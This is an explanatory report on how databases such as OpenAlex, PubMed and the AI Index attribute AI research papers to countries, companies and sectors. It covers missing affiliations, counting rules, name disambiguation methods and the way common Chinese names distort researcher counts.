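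Some affiliations are available elsewhere. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) took affiliations from conference websites and OpenReview, which handles peer review for many AI conferences, but some were missing or too vague to assign to a country. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) reports how many papers in the BLAZE Knowledge Base, a computer science collection, have an institution recorded.

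| Conference | Releases structured affiliations | Papers with an institution in BLAZE |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | No | 74% |
| ICML | No | 70% |
| ICLR | Not covered | 74% |
| AAAI | One per author | 99.96% |
| CVPR (computer vision) | No | 73% |
| ACL (language) | No | 35% |
| ICRA (robotics) | Not covered | 17% |

BLAZE ranks institutions using only conferences with more than 50% coverage. This excludes ICRA, a robotics conference whose results would be misleading, but a laboratory that specialises in robotics will rank lower than it should.

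Affiliations missing from the metadata are usually printed on the paper itself. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) studied 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of language research whose metadata has no affiliations. They had a language model read the top of each PDF, and it found affiliations for 99% of the papers.

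Nobody seems to have published similar rates for OpenAlex or Scopus, or measured how many NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers have a Crossref record. Indirect evidence suggests that OpenAlex records conference papers poorly. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) found that many computer science conference and journal names were missing or muddled in a September 2024 copy of OpenAlex. In *Analysis of the Publication and Document Types in OpenAlex, Web of Science* (2024), most papers without a venue in OpenAlex were conference papers according to other databases. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found affiliations in OpenAlex for only some of the papers it studied, and used a language model to extract the rest from the papers' first pages.

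Analysts often use DBLP, a carefully maintained index of computer science papers, to fill in venues missing from OpenAlex. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* matched 3.7 million papers between the two databases by year, authors' surnames and title. Stanford HAI also uses DBLP to tell conference papers from journal articles. But the study and Stanford HAI both still rely on OpenAlex for affiliations.

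Extracting affiliations from PDFs also introduces errors. Yang and colleagues tested four language models, all now old. For 87% of papers, the best model returned as many affiliations and as many email addresses as there were authors. The worst did so for 19%. This test checks only the length of the lists, so a paper could pass with the wrong employers. Countries are harder to extract. Only 38.5% of the affiliations that Dong and colleagues extracted included one. They took the rest from the institutions' ROR records, which works well for a university with a single campus but not for a multinational company.

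### Company records in OpenAlex

A few companies publish much of industry's AI research. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) found that Google produced almost one in seven of industry's AI papers, while most companies had only a handful. An error in one large company's record can therefore noticeably change the total for industry.

The most detailed check of these records is in *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), written for the research group Epoch AI. It uses OpenAlex data on 66,175 AI papers published between 2010 and mid-2023 to compare 23 companies.

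OpenAlex's links were least complete for OpenAI. The company's name appeared in the affiliation text of 236 papers, but OpenAlex had linked only 81 to it. DeepMind had 801 linked papers, compared with 1,182 that mentioned it. Cottier and colleagues matched titles from OpenAI's website to OpenAlex and found another 82 papers, which doubled the company's total to 163. Without these papers, the data had understated OpenAI's citations, which rose from about 13,000 to 20,000, and overstated its yearly citations per author, which fell from 163 to 96 because the corrected data contained almost twice as many authors.

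OpenAlex also attributed papers to the wrong companies. It listed the Chinese company SenseTime as "Group Sense" so consistently that Cottier and colleagues just changed the name. It labelled a paper by a researcher at Facebook AI Research as "Meta (Israel)", although Cottier and colleagues knew of no link between the author and Meta's Israeli offices. In a country count, such a label could wrongly credit Israel with a paper.

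Republishing a paper can also cause errors. The 2012 paper on AlexNet, an early success of deep learning, appeared again in a magazine in 2017. By then one of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, had moved to OpenAI, and OpenAlex credited the company with the 2017 version. It also mixed up the authors' affiliations, placing Sutskever at Google and Geoffrey Hinton at OpenAI. The original had no company affiliations, so Cottier and colleagues removed the 2017 version. Multiple versions are common. Of the works in their initial list, 14% were duplicates with the same title.

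Researchers estimated how often OpenAlex linked papers to the wrong company by searching the affiliation text for each company's name and related keywords. On average, 9% of a company's papers had no match, and the highest figure was 22%, for Uber. The true error rate is probably much lower, because most of the unmatched papers had no affiliation text. The researchers inspected three papers with missing text, and OpenAlex had linked all three to the right company.

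The corrections barely changed the overall ranking. OpenAI moved up only one place in total citations, and Google and Microsoft led in both papers and citations. But these checks predate OpenAlex's 2025 rewrite and its 2026 matcher, and nobody seems to have repeated them. Dong and colleagues avoid OpenAlex's labels by starting from the PDFs, though they also have to decide which laboratories belong to which company.

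### One laboratory, three possible answers

Microsoft has a large research laboratory in Beijing. An analyst could reasonably credit its papers to China, where the researchers work, to the United States, where the company has its headquarters, or to both. Suppose that Chinese institutions write 50 papers, American institutions write 45, and Microsoft's Beijing laboratory writes another five on its own.

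| Rule | China | United States | China's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| Headquarters | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Both | 55 | 50 | 5 |

Crediting a paper to the country where the company's laboratory is located suits a study of where AI researchers live and work. Crediting it to the country where the company has its headquarters is better for asking which country's companies control the results. Crediting both countries measures participation, but it gives two countries credit for work done in one.

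The choice of rule matters less if the laboratory works with Chinese universities. Under whole counting, China gets a credit for the paper whichever rule the analyst uses, and the rule determines only whether the United States gets one too.

Software can also mix the rules by accident. OpenAlex has separate entries for some companies' national branches, such as "Microsoft (United States)" and "Microsoft Research (United Kingdom)", so it follows the laboratory rule when it matches a paper to the right branch. Dong and colleagues merge Microsoft Research into Microsoft and use the country printed on the paper, or, if there is none, the company's ROR record, which would presumably give the United States. Two papers from the same Beijing office could then count for different countries because only one had "China" in the address. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* used a language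 model to assign a country to each affiliation, and a model given only "Microsoft Research" would probably give the country of the headquarters.

Cottier and colleagues merged each company's branches, partly because OpenAlex's labels for them were unreliable and partly because companies often set research budgets centrally. They found that all the leading Chinese companies except SenseTime received fewer citations per author than Google and Microsoft. This is a fair comparison of companies, but it is weaker evidence about China and the United States, because some of Microsoft's papers may have come from Beijing.

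### Google Brain and DeepMind

Mergers can also distort counts of a laboratory's papers. Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 and merged it with another of its laboratories, Google Brain, in 2023. An analyst who counts papers by the laboratory names listed on them would see Google Brain's output disappear after the merger and DeepMind's jump, even if the same people kept doing the same research. Assigning all the papers to Google avoids the jump but hides the differences between the laboratories.

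Cottier and colleagues counted DeepMind separately from Google because it had long operated independently. DeepMind's 755 papers averaged 91 citations, while Google's 10,094 averaged 43. Combining them would raise Google's average only to about 46, and the table would no longer show DeepMind's much higher figure. A simple name change, such as Facebook's to Meta, is easier to handle because the analyst can treat both names as one company.

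The merger also affects Britain's count. Stanford HAI includes DeepMind's work under Google when it ranks organisations by their notable AI models. It credits Google with 12 notable models in 2025 but the United Kingdom with only one from all organisations. At most one of Google's 12 models can therefore have counted as British, although DeepMind is based in London. In its report for 2025, Stanford HAI counts authors at international organisations towards the headquarters' country unless the paper gives a more specific location.

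### The 100 most-cited papers

Stanford HAI assigns each organisation to the country of its headquarters in its list of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers. To compile the list, it starts with the 150 most-cited papers in OpenAlex, consults Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, narrows the list to 100 through a review, and verifies the authors' affiliations. For its count of all AI papers, it takes the countries from OpenAlex. A paper from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory could therefore count as Chinese in the overall total but American in the top 100.

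Crediting company papers to the country where the laboratory is located could change which country leads. The United States had 46 papers in the top 100 for 2024 and China had 41. Microsoft contributed to five papers on the list. There is no evidence that its Beijing laboratory wrote three of them alone, but if it had, the laboratory rule would put China ahead by 44 to 43.

The list also counts Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. If it counted Hong Kong as part of China, China would take the lead, provided at least six of those papers had no mainland co-author.

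Checking affiliations can't restore a paper that was left out of the initial 150. Company papers may be especially likely to be left out, because OpenAlex seems to miss many of their citations. Cottier and colleagues found that Semantic Scholar had 1.9 times as many citations as OpenAlex on average, but 3.6 times as many for DeepMind and 4.2 times as many for OpenAI. They couldn't tell which database was more accurate.

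Metadata errors might explain part of the decline in papers written only by companies, which fell from 19 of the top 100 in 2022 to six in 2024. But Stanford HAI notes that many company laboratories are publishing less often or disclosing less about their research, which would also reduce the number of such papers.

### Academia's sudden fall

Stanford HAI's AI Index also divides papers by sector, leaving out those with unknown affiliations. Academia's share was 85.9% in 2013 and 84.9% in 2023, according to the 2025 edition. In the next edition, the share for 2024 was only 68.1%.

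| | 2023, from the 2025 edition | 2024, from the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Academia, world | 84.9% | 68.1% |
| Industry, world | 7.1% | 11.5% |
| Government, world | 4.9% | 12.4% |
| Academia, China | 84.5% | 54.7% |
| Industry, China | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Academia, United States | 75.6% | 50.9% |
| Industry, United States | 16.5% | 24.5% |

A real change this fast is very unlikely. Given the Index's figures for China's total output, these shares would mean that Chinese universities' output fell from roughly 48,000 AI papers to 25,000 in a year, and nothing in the Index suggests such a drop.

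The loss of affiliation data can't explain most of the 17-point fall in academia's share either. Credits with a known country made up 79.35% of the Index's total in 2023 and 60.75% in 2024. Even if every credit lost between the two years had belonged to a university, academia's share would still have been about 80% in 2024, which leaves around 12 of the 17 points unexplained. This calculation is approximate because it applies the country figures to sectors.

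The 17-point fall in academia's share is more likely due to a change in method. The new edition's chart of sector shares covers 2013–2024, but its scale stops at 70%. The old figures of around 85% for academia wouldn't fit on it, so Stanford HAI has probably recalculated the earlier years too. If so, the fall comes from comparing two different series, and academia's share may have changed little within the new one.

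The reports don't explain what changed. Both use the same words to describe the method, which assigns sectors by authors' affiliations and lets one paper count for several sectors. Stanford HAI may have switched from counting authors or institutions to counting each sector once per paper. For a paper with nine university authors and one company author, academia's share would drop from 90% to 50%. Such a change would lower academia's share overall and raise every smaller sector's, which matches the reported figures.

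Stanford HAI or OpenAlex may also have reclassified some institutions. Moving the Chinese Academy of Sciences from academia to government, for example, would help explain why government's share in China rose from at most 7% to 25.1%, though it wouldn't explain the rise in American industry's share. These explanations are guesses based on the pattern of the numbers.

Academia's share fell by 24 to 30 points in the United States, Europe and China, but by only 17 points worldwide. Those three regions together have about 59% of the credits with a known country. By a rough calculation, academia's share in all other countries would have to have been close to 90% in both years to produce the world figure. A change in the real world or in OpenAlex would probably have affected those countries too, so Stanford HAI may have calculated the regional and world figures differently.

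Analysts shouldn't compare sector shares across the two editions until Stanford HAI explains the change. Comparisons within an edition are safer. In both editions, industry has a larger share of AI papers in the United States than in China, although the ratio between the two shares falls from 2.1 to 1.4. But if the sector figures use the countries OpenAlex assigns, as the Index's other counts of all papers do, "industry" in China also includes Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing.

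## PubMed and the research on AI in medicine

Counts of medical AI research often start from PubMed because it is free and unusually easy to search by subject. Papers in MEDLINE, its core collection, are tagged with terms from a controlled vocabulary called MeSH, which includes "Artificial Intelligence". Searching by country is much harder. Torvik (2015) notes in *MapAffil* that a search can find most papers on cancer, but that it is nearly impossible to write one that finds the papers from the United Kingdom. Of the affiliations Torvik traced to the UK, only 14% contain the words "United Kingdom", and another 10% mention England, Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland.

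In Torvik's results for biomedicine as a whole, the United States had 4.2 million of the 12.7 million PubMed papers, followed by Japan, the UK, Germany and China (557,000). These totals cover many decades, so they are a poor guide to AI research.

*Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine* (2025) ranks countries by their medical AI articles, although it appears to use Web of Science rather than PubMed. The United States comes first with 9,707 articles, China second with 7,410 and the UK third with 2,287. China has published more per year than the United States since 2022. About 80 articles (0.27%) had no country recorded, too few to change the order of the top five. By comparison, the AI Index had no country for 39% of its credits for 2024.

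The counting rule can still change the size of one country's lead over another. *Evolution of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2025) credits the United States with 28,663 articles and China with 12,740, a ratio of 2.2. Counted by corresponding author, the totals are 6,409 and 3,774, a ratio of 1.7. The larger figures may count every author's appearance separately. For about 25 years PubMed recorded only the first author's affiliation, so analysts had little choice but to credit each paper to one author's country.

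### The first-author rule

The National Library of Medicine (NLM) began recording the first author's address in 1988. According to NLM's *MEDLINE®/PubMed® Data Element (Field) Descriptions*, the address was originally meant to help distinguish authors with the same name. Analysts later used the addresses to count papers by country.

| Date | Change at the NLM |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Starts recording the first author's address |
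| 1995 | Starts adding "USA" to American addresses |
| October 2013 | Stops checking and editing affiliations |
| December 2013 | Starts accepting an affiliation for every author |
| December 2014 | Starts accepting several affiliations per author |

The National Library of Medicine (NLM) stopped limiting PubMed records to the first author's affiliation on 16 December 2013, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *Author, Corporate Author, and Collaborator Affiliation Display Changes* (2013), although the NLM's current field guide gives the year as 2014. The NLM's change log, *Updates to MEDLINE®/PubMed® XML Data Elements*, dates the change to allow several affiliations per author to 16 December 2014. PubMed shows later authors' affiliations only if the publisher supplies them, and the NLM did not add them to older records.

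The change can make international collaboration seem to rise when it has not. Suppose 100 medical AI papers appear in 2012 and another 100 in 2016, with the same mix of authors. In each year, 60 papers have only American authors, 20 have only Chinese authors, 12 have a Chinese first author and American coauthors, and 8 have an American first author and Kenyan coauthors. An analyst using whole counting would find the following.

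| | 2012, first authors only | 2016, all authors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 68 | 80 |
| China | 32 | 32 |
| Kenya | 0 | 8 |
| Papers with more than one country | 0 | 20 |

It seems that Kenya has entered the field and that international papers have gone from nothing to a fifth of the total. China's share of the credits falls from 32% to 27%, although its researchers did the same amount of work. Countries whose researchers usually appear later in the author list gain most from the new rule. Publishers probably started sending the extra affiliations at different times, so in real data the jump would be spread over several years and look like steady growth.

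Counts of American papers could also fall around the same time. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *Changes Coming to Author Affiliations* (2013) warned that searches for American first authors would no longer be comprehensive from 1 October 2013, when the NLM stopped adding "USA" to their addresses. The NLM still asks publishers to include the country, but an analyst who searches for "USA" will miss any paper whose publisher sends only "Boston, MA".

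PubMed's older records leave out some authors. The NLM listed at most ten authors per paper from 1984 to 1995, and at most 25 from 1996 to 1999. A count of researchers would therefore miss five people from a 15-author paper published in 1990, unless someone has since corrected the record. These limits matter little for recent medical AI, but they could exaggerate growth in the number of researchers since the 1990s.

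### Finding the place in an address

Torvik's program, MapAffil, reads an affiliation string and returns a city or, if it can't identify one, a state or country. It uses two dictionaries. One holds about 24,000 names of cities, states and countries, including variants and old names such as Leningrad. The other holds 1.1 million sequences of one to four words that indicate a country, such as "iii friedrich" for Germany. Torvik built the second dictionary from strings that the program had already assigned to one country, keeping sequences that appeared in at least three records and were linked to the same country 99% of the time.

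The program cleans each string, splits it at the commas and looks for pieces that match a place name exactly. It gives lower priority to pieces that merely contain a place name. It gives more weight to city names near the end of the string, because addresses often run from department to institution to city to country. It then compares the candidates with other clues to the country from word sequences, postal codes and email addresses. A few handwritten rules cover exceptions, including one that stops the program from placing Harvard University in the town of Harvard, Massachusetts.

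Combining these clues lets MapAffil find the right country even when an address names the wrong one. It places "Boston Education Centre, Pilgrim Hospital, Lincolnshire, USA" in Boston, England, and a hospital listed in "Montreal, CA, USA" in Canada. The NLM's practice of adding "USA" to addresses may have caused both errors.

Torvik checked a random sample of 300 strings by hand. MapAffil found the right city for 293 of them and put none in the wrong city. For another five it gave only a state or country, so it identified the country for at least 298. With no errors in 300 strings, the true error rate is probably below 1%. GoPubMed, also designed for PubMed, found the right city for 279 strings. Google Maps found it for only 86 of the 132 strings Torvik tried, partly because it often returned no result for long addresses that included departments and emails.

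Most of MapAffil's gaps came from affiliation strings with too little information. One read only "Department of Emergency Medicine", and about 40,000 of the 12.7 million strings contained just an email address. Most of the strings date from before the NLM stopped editing affiliations, so MapAffil could do worse on newer papers.

No program can find an author's country from PubMed alone if PubMed never recorded the author's affiliation. A 2018 edition of the MapAffil data fills some of these gaps with affiliations from PubMed Central, grant records and Microsoft Academic Graph. Analysts who use it for long-term trends should check whether it fills the gaps equally well for every country.

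### How complete recent records are

For recent biomedical papers, missing affiliations are a much smaller problem. In the PubMed Central sample from *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists*, OpenAlex, which draws partly on PubMed, listed no institution for 2.8% of first authors and 3.9% of corresponding authors. The paper treats the last author as the corresponding author, a common convention in biomedicine, so these figures don't cover anyone listed between the first and last authors.

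Gaps this small can cause only a small bias. Suppose that a country has 30% of all first authors, and that every first author with no recorded institution works there. The country's share of first authors with a recorded institution would be 27.2/97.2, or 28.0%, which is two percentage points too low.

But the sample probably has better records than medical AI research as a whole. It contains only English-language papers that PubMed Central offers as reusable full text, and the study matched 98.2% of them to OpenAlex. Journals that supply structured full text are likely to supply good metadata too. A paper on medical imaging at a computer science conference may not be in PubMed, and its record may have the gaps common in conference papers' records.

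### How Author-ity decides who wrote a paper

Counting medical AI researchers also requires working out which papers are by the same person. PubMed's standard author field has only a surname and up to two initials, and its records have included full first names only since 2002. Liu, Islamaj Doğan and colleagues (2013) report in *Author Name Disambiguation for PubMed* that, for more than a tenth of the author names in PubMed, a search would return over 100 papers by several different people.

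*Author name disambiguation in MEDLINE* (Torvik and Smalheiser, 2009) describes Author-ity, an algorithm that separates authors who share a name. It first groups papers by the author's surname and first initial, so papers by C. Martin, Claire Martin and Charles Martin all go into one group. It then compares papers only within each group, because the 15.3 million articles in the 2006 version of MEDLINE would otherwise form about 117 trillion pairs. But if Claire Martin published her early papers as C. Dubois, they are in a different group, and the algorithm never compares them with her later ones.

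Author-ity then compares every pair of papers in the group. It looks for shared co-authors, subject terms, title words and affiliation words, and checks whether the journal and language are the same. It also compares middle initials, first names and email addresses. From these comparisons it builds a similarity profile for each pair, such as "one shared co-author, three shared subject terms, same university, different journals".

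To turn this profile into a probability, the algorithm uses two large sets of training pairs, one in which the papers very probably have the same author and one in which they very probably don't. Let r be the frequency of the profile in the first set divided by its frequency in the second. Let p be the probability, before looking at any details, that two papers in the group have the same author. Then

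probability of the same author = p·r / (p·r + 1 − p)

Suppose that 2% of same-author pairs have this profile but only 0.05% of different-author pairs do, so r is 40. If p is 0.10, the probability that a pair with this profile has the same author is 4/(4 + 0.9), or 82%. For a more common name, p might be 0.01, and the probability would be only 0.4/(0.4 + 0.99), or 29%. This is one reason errors can differ between groups of names.

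A missing affiliation also makes the decision harder. If neither record listed a university, r might fall from 40 to 10, and the probability for p = 0.10 would drop from 82% to 53%. PubMed's first-author rule omitted affiliations for all other authors, which made both their countries and their identities harder to determine.

The probabilities for different pairs can be inconsistent. Suppose Author-ity gives a 0.9 probability that papers A and B have the same author and 0.9 for B and C, but only 0.2 for A and C. If the first two values are right, the probability that all three papers have the same author is at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, so the value for A and C is too low. This can happen when a researcher gradually changes topic, so that the earliest and latest papers have little in common.

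Author-ity corrects such triplets by weighted least squares, which makes the three probabilities consistent while changing them as little as possible. With equal weights, the corrected values in this example would be 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, which are only just consistent because 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4.

In the last step, clustering, the algorithm builds the author profiles. It starts with each paper on its own and joins papers or groups when a shared author is more likely than different ones. A and B join first, since 0.7 is greater than 0.3. C is then compared with both papers, which gives 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for joining and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for staying separate, so C joins them. A and C end up in the same profile even though the direct comparison suggested that different people wrote them. The same process can also merge two people's papers into one profile if a single paper resembles the work of both.

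### Merging and splitting rates

Author-ity produced 6.7 million author profiles from the 2006 version of MEDLINE. Torvik and Smalheiser estimated that merging affected about 0.5% of the profiles and splitting about 2% of the articles, and that recall was about 98.8%. These rates are mainly of historical interest because the newest dataset on Arrowsmith's *Author-ity* page dates from 2018 and can't identify who wrote more recent medical AI papers.

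The NLM built its own system to improve searches by author name, which made up about 36% of PubMed queries in 2009. Like Author-ity, it groups papers by surname and first initial, estimates the probability that each pair shares an author, corrects inconsistencies and clusters the papers. Its training examples of same-author pairs were 6.7 million pairs of papers with rare author names. Liu and colleagues then checked random pairs by hand and compared the results with those of an existing system.

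| Share of pairs with an error | Existing system | NLM's system |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 10.1% | 2.2% |
| Splitting | 1.8% | 7.7% |
| Total | 11.9% | 9.9% |

The merging rate of 10.1% isn't comparable with Author-ity's 0.5%, because the first is a share of pairs of papers and the second is a share of profiles. In a hypothetical database of 1,000 profiles, 995 each contain five papers by one person, and the other five each merge two people who wrote 20 papers each. Only 0.5% of the profiles contain a merging error, but 2,000 of the 13,850 pairs of papers within profiles (14%) join the work of different people. Large merged profiles raise a rate based on pairs much more than one based on profiles.

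The NLM's system makes fewer errors in total, but it isn't necessarily better for counting researchers. Its designers gave priority to not merging different people into one author, which helps someone looking for one person's papers. After they added the system to PubMed, the share of author searches that led to a click rose from 34.9% to 36.9%. But the system also splits more people into several authors, which could inflate a count of researchers. It treats a person who changes surname as two people.

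Lerchenmueller and Sorenson (2016), in *Author Disambiguation in PubMed*, tested Author-ity on a much larger scale. They used the identifiers that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) assigns to the scientists it funds, which gave them 355,921 articles by 36,987 people. Author-ity's precision was 99.51% and its recall 99.64%, and both were stable across common and uncommon surnames, ethnic backgrounds and levels of productivity.

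Those results are excellent but may not apply to everyone in medical AI. All the scientists in the test had won a major NIH grant, so the test provides little evidence about students with one or two papers or researchers who have worked only outside the United States. Later versions of Author-ity also use grants as evidence, which may have made NIH-funded scientists easier to identify.

A 2024 extension of the NLM's algorithm assigns more than 35 million PubMed articles to over 21 million authors. It adds ORCID data, which should help most with authors who use ORCID. Nobody seems to have published separate figures for medical AI on how often different people are merged into one author or one person is split into several. Many authors in that field come from computer science, and much of their work may be outside PubMed.

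## Author profiles and researchers with common Chinese names

Counting China's AI researchers requires distinguishing between many people whose names look identical in Latin letters. Databases can merge several people into one profile or split one person's work across several profiles. Both errors seem to be more common for Chinese names than for most others, so a headcount can be too low or too high.

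### Why the names look alike

About 2,000 Han Chinese surnames are in use, but the 100 most common cover around 87% of the population, according to She, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I*. Nearly a quarter of Chinese people have the surname Wang, Zhang or Li. Given names vary far more, because parents can choose from so many characters, but much of this variety disappears in Pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in Latin letters. The names 王伟 (Wáng Wěi), 王威 (Wáng Wēi) and 王维 (Wáng Wéi) differ in tone, but papers leave out the tone marks, so all three become "Wang Wei". Even tone marks wouldn't separate every name, since 王威 and 王薇 are both Wáng Wēi.

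Chinese names also lack the middle names that help distinguish Western authors. Because Chinese names put the surname first, some records have "Wei Wang" and others "Wang Wei" for the same person. An algorithm that only compares papers with the same surname and first initial, as Author-ity does, would never compare these records.

Korean names have a similar problem, because almost half of Koreans have the surname Kim, Lee or Park. Common Indian surnames such as Kumar cause errors too.

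As a group of researchers grows, the number of pairs who share a name grows faster than the group itself. Suppose that any two researchers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of having names spelled the same way. A group of 1,000 researchers contains about 500,000 pairs, so about 50 pairs would share a name. A group of 10,000 would have about 5,000 such pairs. As more Chinese researchers publish, they therefore become harder to tell apart by name, even though naming customs haven't changed.

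She and colleagues measured the effect of spelling directly. They took 65,241 papers from 20 Chinese physics journals, with the authors' names in Chinese characters, and made a second copy with the names in Pinyin and the text in English. This reduced the number of distinct names from 81,177 to 68,601. They then ran the same algorithm on both copies. It assigns two papers with the same author name to one person if the papers share a co-author or an institution, have similar content, or one cites the other.

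The algorithm found 106,411 people in the first copy and 99,222 in the second, 6.8% fewer, although both contain papers by the same people. Most of this difference must come from the spelling of names, because similarity of content decided only about 1% of the matches. Pinyin also weakens the other evidence. For example, two people called Wang Wei who have each worked with a different Li Na will seem to share a co-author.

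In a hand check of 80 pairs of papers, the algorithm's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.89 with characters and 0.88 with Pinyin. Both names in every pair had the same characters, so the similar scores don't show whether the algorithm can separate 王伟 from 王威 when both are written as "Wang Wei".

Chinese characters don't completely resolve ambiguity between authors' names. *Does the Web of Science Accurately Represent Chinese Scientific Performance?* (2018) describes resolving 120,953 ambiguous records of Chinese authors by hand. The exceptional cases were people who shared a name and worked in the same institution or discipline.

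### Two countries with equal research

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 researchers, and each researcher has written ten papers alone. Each researcher's most cited paper has 10 citations, the next has 9, and so on down to 1. Nobody has changed employer. In country A, the database merges 200 researchers into 100 pairs, each with people at different universities. In country B, it merges only 20 researchers, into 10 pairs. The last column shows what would happen in country B if the database merged nobody but split the papers of 200 researchers evenly between two profiles each.

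| | Correct | Country A, 20% merged | Country B, 2% merged | Country B, 20% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent researchers | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 1,200 |
| Papers per researcher | 10 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 8.3 |
| Average h-index | 5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Researchers with two employers | 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Total papers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which h of their papers have at least h citations each. Everyone in the example has a true h-index of 5, but a profile that merges two of them has 7. A joint list of the 110 profiles with the highest h-index would therefore contain only merged pairs, 100 from country A and 10 from country B. Merging lowers country A's headcount by only 10%, but it gives the country 91% of the places on a list that the two countries should share equally.

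Merging also creates false moves between employers. Borrego and Urbano found that their own OpenAlex profiles listed eight and eleven past institutions, respectively, where they had never worked, although wrong affiliations on single papers can also cause this. Splitting can hide a real move, because the papers from each job may end up in different profiles.

The two errors can cancel out in a headcount. If the database also split 100 other researchers in country A between two profiles each, it would show exactly 1,000 researchers, even though 300 of them had a wrong profile.

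A merged profile can also combine researchers in two countries. If a Wei Zhang in Nanjing and a Wei Zhang in Boston share a profile, one of the two countries is undercounted by one researcher. Many people with Chinese names work in the United States, so these errors affect the American headcount too.

Total papers are the same in every column because a country's paper count depends on the affiliations listed on each paper. Errors in author profiles therefore don't change the national paper counts in the AI Index and similar reports, unless the database fills in a missing affiliation from an author's other papers.

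### "Y Wang" and the top 1%

The best-known case of a list of top scientists merging different researchers is Essential Science Indicators, a product based on Web of Science that lists the most-cited 1% of researchers and identifies them by surname and initials. Harzing (2015) found in *Health warning* that the three most productive entries on the list were Y Wang, Y Zhang and Y Li, each with around 30,000 papers in ten years, or almost nine a day. The ten latest papers listed under Y Wang came from people with six different given names.

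Full given names only partly helped to tell researchers apart. The name "Yang Wang" still appeared on about 2,500 papers, with affiliations at more than 100 universities. At Fudan University alone, it appeared in neurosurgery, mechanical engineering and public health, among other departments.

Merged profiles get onto the list because it ranks people by total citations. A profile that merged a hundred researchers with 40 citations each would have 4,000, more than the average of 3,509 for listed researchers with uncommon surnames.

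Harzing compared researchers on the list by the origin of their surnames. The uncommon surnames appeared fewer than five times.

| Surname | Papers in ten years | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon, any origin | 115 | 64.3 |
| Common, English-speaking countries | 169 | 43.0 |
| Common, Indian | 598 | 25.6 |
| Common, Chinese | 762 | 18.6 |
| Common, Japanese | 930 | 17.0 |
| Common, Korean | 1,118 | 16.5 |

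Merging people who share a name into one profile inflates the number of papers but dilutes citations per paper, because it combines a few highly cited people with many others. The same list can therefore make Chinese researchers look either dominant or mediocre, depending on how it is sorted. Chinese names made up 62.8% of the 1,000 most productive researchers, but Asian names almost disappeared from the top when Harzing sorted by citations per paper.

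The problem has since grown. *The myth of the academic superstar* (Harzing, 2026) analysed the December 2025 edition, in which Y Wang published 40 papers a day. Of the 100 most productive entries, 92 had Chinese names, six had Korean names and two were called Kumar. The highest-ranked name from an English-speaking country, J Smith, came 1,738th. Looking at a single field didn't solve the problem, since the top 100 in economics and business still averaged 34 papers a year.

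Essential Science Indicators is an extreme case because it does little to separate people with the same surname and initials. Databases with real author profiles have fewer of these errors, but even a few can distort the top of a ranking.

### OpenAlex's author profiles

OpenAlex replaced its author system in July 2023 and gave every author a new identifier. Its description of the new system calls it significantly improved but gives no figures for precision or recall. In March 2026, *Author profile work coming soon* (Demes, 2026) asked users for hand-checked lists of researchers' papers so that OpenAlex could measure both.

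OpenAlex introduced new errors when it tried to improve its author profiles with ORCID data. *Recent bugs in name disambiguation* (Priem, 2024) explains that OpenAlex connected 56 million more authorships to an ORCID iD, but some ORCID records contained mistakes. An ORCID record also lists a person's papers without saying which of the authors on each paper that person is. OpenAlex had to work this out from the names, and sometimes picked the wrong author. One wrong link could cause others, because matching a paper to one person means taking it away from another.

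In its 2026 roadmap, OpenAlex promised a complete rewrite of the system by the end of March, but it finished only part of the work on time. By its spring meeting, it had split about 3.2 million merged profiles and built a program that correctly separated given names from surnames for 89–93% of 15,000 test names. It still had to rejoin profiles that it had wrongly split and fix cases in which the software had merged people with completely different names because their other details looked similar.

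The most recent test, *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (Porter, 2026), compares OpenAlex and Dimensions with the records that 30 institutions keep of their own researchers' papers. A researcher or colleague usually confirms each paper in these records. The results describe both databases as of October 2026.

| | OpenAlex | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attributed papers that the institution confirms | 50.4% | 69.6% |
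| Share of the institution's confirmed links found | 83% | 91% |
| Researchers split between profiles | 35.1% | 19.6% |
| Profiles that span more than 40 institutions | 137,947 | 4,166 |

The first row is a rough lower limit on precision, because the researcher may have written some of the unconfirmed papers without the institution recording them. OpenAlex's true precision could therefore be well above 50%. The second row, calculated from Porter's totals, measures recall for an analyst who finds all of a researcher's profiles. When Porter kept only the best profile for each person and dropped those that spanned more than 40 institutions, average recall fell to 70% for OpenAlex and 86% for Dimensions.

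Only about 0.1% of OpenAlex profiles span more than 40 institutions, but many of them could appear near the top of a ranking by number of papers. Augustyn (2024), in *Issue with affiliation assignments and name disamgibuation*, found one author record with 434,622 works. That record may have been a catch-all rather than a merger of namesakes, since OpenAlex keeps a special "author" for names it can't process. Either way, it would have ranked first unless an analyst removed it.

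Splitting one researcher into several profiles is common enough to inflate headcounts. More than half of OpenAlex's author profiles for journal articles contain a single paper. Excluding these profiles would remove many real newcomers, and 32.8% of the researchers in Porter's test would still be split.

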